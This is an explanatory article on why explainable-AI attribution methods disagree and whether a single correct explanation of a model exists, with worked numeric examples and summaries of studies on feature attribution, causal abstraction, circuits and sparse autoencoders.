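# Explanation disagreement and the idea of a single optimal explanation

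## What explanation methods report and how often they disagree

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A lender may need to tell an applicant why its model rated her a bad risk. A developer may want to check that an image classifier responds to the animal in a photograph rather than the snow behind it. For most modern models, nobody can read these reasons directly from the inner workings, so researchers have built post hoc explanation methods, which take a finished model and produce an explanation of one output. Dozens of these methods now exist, and two of them often give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model. Researchers call this explanation disagreement. There is usually no ground truth, meaning an independently known correct explanation, to check them against.

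Explanation methods compute rather different things under the same name. It is natural to hope that every output has one optimal explanation and that finding it would end conflicts between methods, but whether this hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what the methods compute.

### Outputs, attributions and baselines

A model here is a function f that takes a list of input values x = (x1, …, xd), called features, and returns a number f(x), called the output. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the output is the score for one class, such as "high risk". A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it.

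To measure what a feature contributed, a method has to compare the model's output with and without that feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method replaces the features it treats as absent with a set of reference values, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, lists common baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, or a blurred copy of an image. Most of the methods it covers take the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, and divide it among the features.

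### Five methods on a model with three features

The model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 outputs 5 for the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0, 0), which leaves a difference of 5 to explain. The model is fully known. Features x1 and x2 together add 3, either one without the other adds nothing, and x3 adds 2 regardless of the other features.

The simplest method switches one feature from its baseline value to its actual value, leaves the others at baseline, and records how much the output rises. Switching on x1 gives f(1, 0, 0) = 0, switching on x2 also gives 0, and switching on x3 gives 2, so the attribution is (0, 0, 2).

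Occlusion starts from the full input, resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output drops. Resetting x1 lowers the output from 5 to 2, and so does resetting x2. Resetting x3 lowers it from 5 to 3. The attribution is therefore (3, 3, 2).

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which features can be added. Write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is then

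φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Three features can arrive in six orders. In three of them x2 is already present when x1 arrives, and x1 adds 3; in the other three it adds 0. The average is 1.5. By symmetry x2 also gets 1.5, and x3 gets 2. SHAP is a family of tools that compute or estimate these values for machine-learning models, and KernelSHAP is the member of the family that works on any model.

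LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results and reports the coefficients. The three-feature model has eight possible copies, with each feature either on or off. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 2). If a copy's weight is divided by four for each feature switched off, the coefficients become (2.4, 2.4, 2).

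Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies this average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The gradient for x1 is 3·x2, which rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the line, so its average is 1.5. The result is (1.5, 1.5, 2).

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Top feature |
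|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | x3 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | x1 and x2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | x3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | x3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | x3 |
| LIME, weight quartered for each feature off | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 6.8 | x1 and x2 |

The top feature changes with the method, and within LIME it changes with a single setting. The formula is known and the arithmetic is exact, so neither missing information nor sampling error can explain the disagreement. It comes from the product 3·x1·x2, which is an interaction, meaning a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and cannot be split into separate contributions. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies correlation between features as another source of disagreement.

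### What practitioners count as a disagreement

Real models have more features and no convenient formula, so the extent of disagreement has to be measured. The standard measures come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), published in final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The researchers first held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the methods disagree.

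The interviewees were fairly consistent about what they meant by disagreement. Of the 25, 21 considered the set of top features, usually the top five to ten, the most critical information in an explanation, and counted a different set as a disagreement. Nineteen also looked at the sign of a feature's contribution. One described two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted for the denial in one and against it in the other. Eighteen cared about the order of the top features, and 16 about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Hardly anyone compared the raw numbers, because 24 thought that values from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

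Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four use only the k features whose attributions are largest in absolute value. The table shows all six measures for the occlusion and Shapley attributions above, with k = 2 and x1 ranked ahead of x2 where they tie.

| Measure | What it computes | Occlusion against Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations have in common | 1/2 |
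| Rank agreement | Share that are in common and hold the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in common and have the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in common with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 1/3 |

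These scores should be compared with what chance would produce. For two random orderings of d features, the expected feature agreement among the top k is k/d, the expected rank agreement is 1/d, the expected pairwise rank agreement is one half, and the expected rank correlation is zero. If the top five of seven features are compared, two unrelated methods would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. Among forty words, even a rank agreement as low as 0.1 is four times the 0.025 expected by chance.

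### The size of the disagreement

For their experiments Krishna and colleagues used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features on each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label of low or high risk of reoffending
- German Credit, with twenty features on each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, a collection of 127,600 sentences from news articles, sorted by topic
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, together with images from a smaller set, PASCAL VOC 2012, that come already divided into regions

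They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on the two tabular datasets, and a recurrent neural network (an LSTM) on the news text. They used a ready-made image classifier, ResNet-18, for the photographs.

They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient at the input, the gradient multiplied by the input value, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points near the input. Only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on tree models, which have no usable gradients. For methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more than is usually recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the conflicts they found.

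On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For those people, features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The average correlations were less extreme and depended heavily on the pair. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but agreement between these two groups was consistently poorer. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and it was at least as strong for the neural network as for the logistic regression. The number of features seems to have a limited effect. A further comparison of four tabular datasets with between 7 and 128 features showed no drastic change in disagreement, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest.

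The methods disagreed more on text. For the top 11 words of each sentence, about a quarter of the average sentence length, most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.113. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, so some pairs of methods shared many top words but ranked them differently.

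The image results show how much the agreement between methods depends on what counts as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. When the gradient methods scored single pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The two comparisons involved different methods, so the gap is not purely an effect of scoring regions rather than pixels. Krishna and colleagues also found somewhat less disagreement with softer measures, such as one that gives partial credit when a feature has nearly the same rank in both lists.

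*Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) measured agreement between methods on a different task. It used two language models that write summaries, BART and PEGASUS, and 500 news articles for each, from the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail collections. Four methods scored how much each sentence of an article contributed to the summary: LIME; Gradient SHAP, which combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients; DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input; and attention, the weights with which the model itself combines parts of the text. On XSum, the average rank correlation between pairs of methods ranged from 0.10 (attention and LIME) to 0.64 (attention and DeepLIFT). On CNN/Daily Mail, where the articles are longer, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.44.

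Some of their other figures indicate less agreement than they seem to. Pairwise rank agreement on XSum was between 0.54 and 0.75, but random orderings would give 0.5, so the lowest value is close to chance. The highest feature agreement, 0.75 between attention and DeepLIFT, was for the top 11 sentences of articles that average 431 words. At roughly twenty words per sentence, that is about half the article.

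Counterfactual explanations, which are not attributions, also conflict with one another. They describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared 92,000 explanations from several methods and found very high disagreement. Someone with bad intentions could exploit this disagreement by choosing an explanation that mentions a feature they want included or omits one they want hidden.

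### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs, all for the COMPAS neural network. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. Because the researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, this figure can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is, but it does suggest that the disagreement measures match what people notice.

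The participants were then asked which explanation they would rely on, and in 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7.0% of the conflicts that involved that method. Of the reasons they gave, 33% were about the method's reputation, either that its theory seemed more rigorous or that its paper was newer. Another 32% were based on intuition, such as one participant's view that prior convictions ought to matter. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data.

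None of these reasons bears directly on what the network did with that defendant. A match with intuition is evidence of plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A plausible explanation can still be low in faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the model does. If the network had learned something strange, the faithful explanation would look strange too, and a participant who went by intuition would reject it.

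Krishna and colleagues also asked how people handle disagreement in their daily work. Half of those who answered used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or whichever software package has good documentation. Another 36% had no way of resolving it. The paper adds these groups together to report that 86% rely on ad hoc heuristics or do not know what to do. Only 14 participants said that they had met disagreement at work, so the 86% is about twelve people. The 84% from the interviews also calls for caution, because the researchers recruited through explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, and people who habitually run several methods have more chances to see them conflict. Both figures are good evidence that specialists know the problem and lack a settled procedure for it, but they are poor evidence about data scientists in general.

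The remaining 14%, two people, said they would use a quantitative measure of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that such measures conflict with one another.

### Disagreement about one model and differences between models

A similar-looking problem arises when the method stays fixed and the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. The rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Attributions tended to agree when the models were of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but often disagreed between a tree-based model and a linear one. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one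 model's explanation and age in the other's. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also reports low agreement among the explanations of similarly accurate scene-understanding models. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no consensus among several rankings) to 1 (perfect consensus). The average was 0.32 for one family of models and 0.07 for another.

These numbers should not be added to the ones for conflicting methods, because attributions for two different models can differ and both be right. If x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1 in a dataset, the model g = 3·x1 + 2·x3 gives the same outputs as f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 on every case in the data. The Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are still different, (3, 0, 2) for g and (1.5, 1.5, 2) for f, because f uses x2 and g does not. An applicant might reasonably object that her explanation depends on which model the bank happened to buy,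 but that objection concerns the choice of model.

Explanation disagreement in the strict sense cannot be resolved that way, because the methods give different lists for the same function, input and output. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reports that practitioners therefore have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that "which is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question, since the answer depends on which axioms, or formal requirements on an attribution, one prefers. They may be right, but the claim needs an argument, because people who ask why a model refused them a loan do not normally think they are asking about axioms. In the three-feature model, occlusion ranks x1 and x2 first and the Shapley value ranks x3 first, and both calculations are free of error. This leaves open whether one of them is the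 right explanation of the output 5, and by what standard.

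## What could count as the correct explanation of a model

Knowing the whole formula f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 does not settle which explanation of its output is correct, and the same problem arises for large models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who can record and alter brain activity with unlimited precision. They point out that many authors over several decades have argued that such scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers who study artificial neural networks already have this kind of access. They can read every weight (a number the network learns in training) and record or overwrite the activity of every neuron, limited only by computing power.

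Researchers who know every weight in a network still need a rule for choosing among explanations of it. An explanation has to leave out nearly everything about the network, because a list of billions of weights explains nothing, and the weights don't determine what to leave out. A ground truth would determine that, and researchers have looked for one in data they generate from a known formula, in the judgement of human annotators, and in the mechanism inside the network.

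### Answers planted in the data

The most direct way to get a ground truth is to write down a formula, generate data from it, and train a network on that data. A researcher can then check whether an explanation method recovers the formula. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, did this for tabular data. In their main simulations, the outcome was a sum of twelve terms plus random noise. Each term depended on one feature, and its value in a particular case was the contribution that a good attribution should match. They repeated each setting 200 times and used the Pearson correlation on 1,000 test cases to measure how closely each feature's attributions followed its contributions in the formula.

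Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT correlated strongly with the planted contributions when the baseline was the average of each feature, and so did the methods that approximate Shapley values. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but much worse on non-linear ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed on every type of effect, with correlations that scattered around zero for continuous features and were sometimes negative for categorical ones.

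The gradient was calculated correctly, but it failed because it measures the output's sensitivity to a feature, whereas the planted terms are shares of the output. Koenen and Wright also give a smaller example, in which the outcome is X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise. The gradient of the squared term is 2·x3, so when x3 is −1 the term adds 1 to the outcome while its gradient is −2. For X1 the gradient is always 1, whether the feature adds 3 to the outcome or subtracts 3. Some earlier benchmarks used the exact gradients of a known formula as the correct answer. Koenen and Wright object that this is the wrong reference for any method meant to decompose the output into contributions.

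By the same reasoning, the planted terms are the wrong reference for the gradient. In another simulation, only ten of twenty features affected the outcome, and the task was to identify them. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear and categorical effects, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline, which had done well before, showed clear weaknesses. Which method performs best depends on which known fact about the formula the researcher uses to judge the explanations.

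### Even a linear model leaves a choice

Even for a linear model, whose coefficients are visible, more than one attribution could count as correct. Consider g = 3·x1 + 2·x3 and a case with x1 = 1 and x3 = 4, which gives an output of 11. Suppose the average case has x1 = 0 and x3 = 4, which gives an output of 8. At least three sets of numbers could then count as the correct attribution.

| Candidate | x1 | x3 | What the numbers measure |
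|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 2 | Change in the output if the feature rises by one |
| Coefficient times input | 3 | 8 | Share of the output 11 |
| Coefficient times distance from the average | 3 | 0 | Share of the difference, 3, from the average case |

All three are true of g, but they differ on whether x3 is the most important feature, the less important one, or irrelevant. Koenen and Wright treat the coefficient times the input as the ideal and accept anything proportional to it. Their correlation measure does not distinguish the last two rows of the table, because subtracting a constant (here 8) from every case leaves a correlation unchanged. But the subtraction changes the ranking of features in a single case, which is what the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues cared about.

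Other benchmarks use the bare coefficients as the ground truth for every prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that this is wrong for explanations of single predictions, because the coefficients are the same for every case. A second case with x1 = 4 and x3 = 1 gets contributions of 12 and 2, while the first case gets 3 and 8. The order of the two features is reversed, yet the ground truth is (3, 2) for both cases. They add that comparing only ranks and signs makes the test very coarse. An explanation that ranks the first of two features higher gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01.

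Planted answers are most useful for refuting a method. If a network does not use a feature, that feature should score roughly zero whether the scores measure sensitivities or shares, so a method that ranks it first is wrong. A planted formula helps determine how much each useful feature contributed only if people already agree on what a contribution is.

Success on planted data may also not carry over to other networks. The formula describes the data, and a network trained on the data may not have learned it. Koenen and Wright planted effects of different strengths and expected weaker agreement for the weak ones, because networks learn them less well. A low score may therefore mean that the network failed to learn the effect, not that the explanation method is flawed. The difficulty grows when features are correlated, because a network can then use one feature in place of another. A faithful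 explanation would credit the feature the network used and score lower as a result.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations contained no correlated features and no interactions. Their main conclusion, that differences in baseline cause most of the disagreement between methods, is largely true when the model is a sum of separate terms. Once the baseline is fixed, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give each feature exactly its own term. But the attributions for f in the previous section all used the baseline (0, 0, 0) and still conflicted, because x1 and x2 have an effect only together. An image classifier or a language model surely resembles f in this respect more than it resembles a sum, so a good result on additive data is fairly weak evidence about such models.

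### What people mark as relevant

Reference answers can also come from human judgement. Annotators outline the object in a photograph or underline the words that justify a label, and an explanation scores well if it picks out the same region or words. The table compares two classifiers on a photograph of an animal in snow, in which annotators have outlined the animal. One classifier responds to the animal and the other responds to the snow.

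| Classifier responds to | Explanation highlights | Faithful? | Matches the annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | Yes | Yes |
| Animal | Snow | No | No |
| Snow | Snow | Yes | No |
| Snow | Animal | No | Yes |

The annotation is a good guide to faithfulness only if the classifier uses the evidence that people would use. For the classifier that responds to snow, comparing explanations with the annotation would reject the true explanation and accept the false one. Yet people usually want an explanation in order to find out whether the classifier uses the right evidence. Rawal and colleagues observe that evaluators of image explanations often give credit for the "correct" region regardless of whether the model used it. They propose the general principle that a measure of explanation quality should depend on the model. A fixed annotation violates this principle because it stays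 the same when one model is replaced with another.

Agreement with annotators therefore measures plausibility. A mismatch with the annotation is still evidence of a fault in the model if the developer has independent reasons to think the explanation is faithful. A match is less informative, partly because someone may have designed the explanation to match. Rawal and colleagues describe fairwashing attacks, in which an explanation presents a protected attribute as unimportant although it determined the prediction. Such an explanation would look reasonable to an annotator.

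User studies can test more than plausibility, for example whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. But according to a survey that Rawal and colleagues cite, only about one in seven of some 300 papers proposing new explanation methods tested them on users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

### The mechanism inside the network

The last candidate is the computation itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding a simple algorithm that it carries out and the parts that carry out each step. If every network had exactly one such algorithm in one place, that algorithm would be a far better ground truth than the other two candidates, because it would concern the model rather than the data and would not depend on what people find convincing.

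Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria guarantee a single correct explanation. In statistical terms, they asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria allow only one. They trained networks small enough to check enormous numbers of candidate explanations by brute force.

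Their leading example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The algorithms give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which steps the network goes through.

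Many researchers begin by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output and reproduces the behaviour by itself. They then work out what each part of the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues enumerated every circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour without error. They found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, or about 45,500 in all.

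One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 if both inputs are 0, 0.4 if one is 1, and 0.9 if both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any activity above 0.2 counts as "on", but AND if only activity above 0.6 does. Both interpretations fit the recorded activity, and each can lead to further choices in the next layer.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although Méloux and colleagues examined only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not bring it down to one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

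Some of this variety is shallow, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and a harmless connection can be present or absent. The different readings of one circuit are more troubling, since a neuron that computes AND plays a different role in an algorithm from one that computes OR.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Other researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for a part that might implement it. The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a correct higher-level description of a network if the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions.

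To apply the test to the three-feature model, suppose a network has learned to reproduce f on inputs of zeros and ones. One candidate algorithm first computes P, which is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and then outputs 3·P + 2·x3. Take a base input (1, 1, 1), for which the output is 5, and a source input (1, 0, 0), for which P is 0. If P takes its value from the source and everything else stays the same, the algorithm outputs 2. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activity that supposedly represents P from the source run into the base run, then checks whether the network also outputs 2.

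A rival algorithm might store only Q = x1 at that point and output 3·Q·x2 + 2·x3. The same swap leaves this algorithm's output at 5, since Q is 1 for both inputs. Swaps can thus distinguish algorithms whose ordinary outputs are identical. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

This is a demanding test, but Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations pass it too. They tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR on the network described above. Both passed with perfect accuracy, under a total of 159 different assignments of their steps to neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement under interventions does not settle where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented.

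The problem gets worse when researchers stop assuming that a variable such as P is stored in particular neurons. It may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to translate the neurons' activity into new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task.

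Their theorem needs some further assumptions, which they argue hold well enough in practice:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the order of the algorithm's steps.

The assumptions about layers suggest why the result holds. If a layer's activity still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from that activity. If every output can also be produced by some state of the layer, the map can set the layer to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

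Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can find such maps by training. In one experiment, a small network judged whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both or unequal in both. Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, located the intermediate steps of two algorithms in the early layers but did much worse in the third. This difference between layers vanished with non-linear maps, so the linear results alone can't establish where the network carries out those steps. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

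Sutter and colleagues found a starker result for language models. They used Pythia models (a family of open language models made for research) with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the larger models learn this task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it follows one. However, for one algorithm in the experiment with vectors, accuracy stayed at about 50% whatever the map, probably because the map was too small.

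This problem also arose in an older philosophical debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. One early account held that it does so if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this account was too permissive and needed stricter criteria. Geiger and colleagues also give an example of two quite different algorithms that translate into each other. One circuit checks whether a1 equals a2 and whether a3 equals a4, then compares the two results. The other checks whether a1 equals a2 and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. A one-to-one recoding of the intermediate values turns either circuit into the other, and under that recoding, corresponding interventions always have the same effects in both.

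### Features that change with the random seed

Describing a mechanism requires identifying its parts. Single neurons are often a poor choice, because one neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's internal activity. Its encoder turns the activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero in any one case, and its decoder reconstructs the activity from that list. Each position in the list is a learned feature, such as one that becomes active on adverbs of frequency. These features are patterns inside the model, unlike the input features x1 to x3. Some researchers hoped they would turn out to be the units that the model itself uses in its computation.

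If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it ought to find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a counterpart in the other and called the feature shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while those with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

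Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One picked out abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Overlap was greater for some older types of autoencoder and after longer training, and smaller for autoencoders with more features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the method gives a useful decomposition of the model's activity rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

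A larger study has since softened this conclusion. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about three-quarters of the others, but few features were close to this average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing some stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

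The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity, as two surveyors can map one field with axes that point in different directions. On this account, researchers can identify the region but not a unique set of features within it. That is a gain, but researchers attach their labels and explanations to the individual features.

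### Whether the alternatives are really different

The same reply could apply to circuits, since many circuits might be slightly different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simple copying task. A model sees a sequence of words, then some distractors, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with an algorithm that deletes connections whose removal hardly affects the output, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others.

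Repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different circuits. The overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. But connections that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Connections specific to one range of word frequencies helped almost as much on the other ranges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two rules that they had confirmed depended on different components. The tests found distinct mechanisms in those models.

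Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that the extraction algorithm samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. For this task, then, an explanation based on the core these circuits share is much better supported than one based on a particular set of connections. The researchers did not test for differences at the level of word positions or of features within a component. Their result also doesn't help us choose between the competing explanations of the XOR network, because those explanations involve different steps.

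Sometimes the alternative explanations have nothing in common. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. For each question he chose twelve neurons and replaced their activity with their activity from a question whose answer was Simba. This usually shifted the model's answer from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the activity of all twelve reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. These results are based on the model's relative preference for the two answers. Yavuz did not check what text the model would produce when only one of the separate subsets was changed.

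These cases can still have a correct explanation. If two separate groups of neurons can each shift the answer, that is a definite fact about the model, and a description of both groups is better than a description of only one. But there is then no single smallest group that counts as "the neurons responsible".

### Stricter criteria

Researchers who still want one explanation can add criteria to rule out more candidates. For causal abstraction, it is natural to restrict the alignment maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in the mango experiment. The accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start. But they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument that the model stores information linearly, and evidence is growing that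 some models store some information in other ways.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that responds to the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot influence anything. To put numbers on the example, suppose a coordinate n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" when n is positive. Let the idle neuron g be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman".

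A linear map can replace n and g with their sum and their difference. Take "The man next to the counter" as the base and "The woman next to the counter" as the source. The base has a sum of −4 and a difference (n − g) of 2, and the source has a sum of 2. Copying the source's sum into the base and converting back gives n = 2 and g = 0, so the model now writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number. Gender has no such effect in the model, and the map has only connected a neuron that carries gender to a direction that changes the output. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the same researchers found such parasite features with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

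Another criterion is whether an explanation holds for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names that had not occurred in training, accuracy was low, which suggests that the maps had memorised names. Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of admissible mappings is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This seems right, though incomplete, because an explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it explains very little.

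Testing an explanation's predictions on new inputs is not enough, though, if the intervention stays the same. In another experiment, Yavuz found twelve neurons in a model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Yavuz then replaced the twelve neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals. The answers hardly changed, because the neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question. So the neurons affect the answer, but there is no sign that they carry information specific to one capital, such as Paris. Zeroing them on more questions would not have revealed this.

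Simplicity, the criterion many people think of first, often does not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. Ties are also common. For the *Lion King* question in one of Yavuz's models, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons, and at least four different subsets of that size changed it. With alignment maps, a simpler map is usually less accurate, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Causal abstraction cannot settle this trade-off by itself because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an algorithm either is an abstraction of the network or is not. Such a pass-or-fail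 test cannot rank partial explanations or identify the best of several that pass.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue more modestly that researchers should state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one mechanism. They say a high test score shows what changed when somebody intervened, and that inferring a particular mechanism from this requires further assumptions. They audited 30 papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, so they could have missed assumptions stated later. When they examined ten papers more closely, including by searching the main text, they found that six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all.

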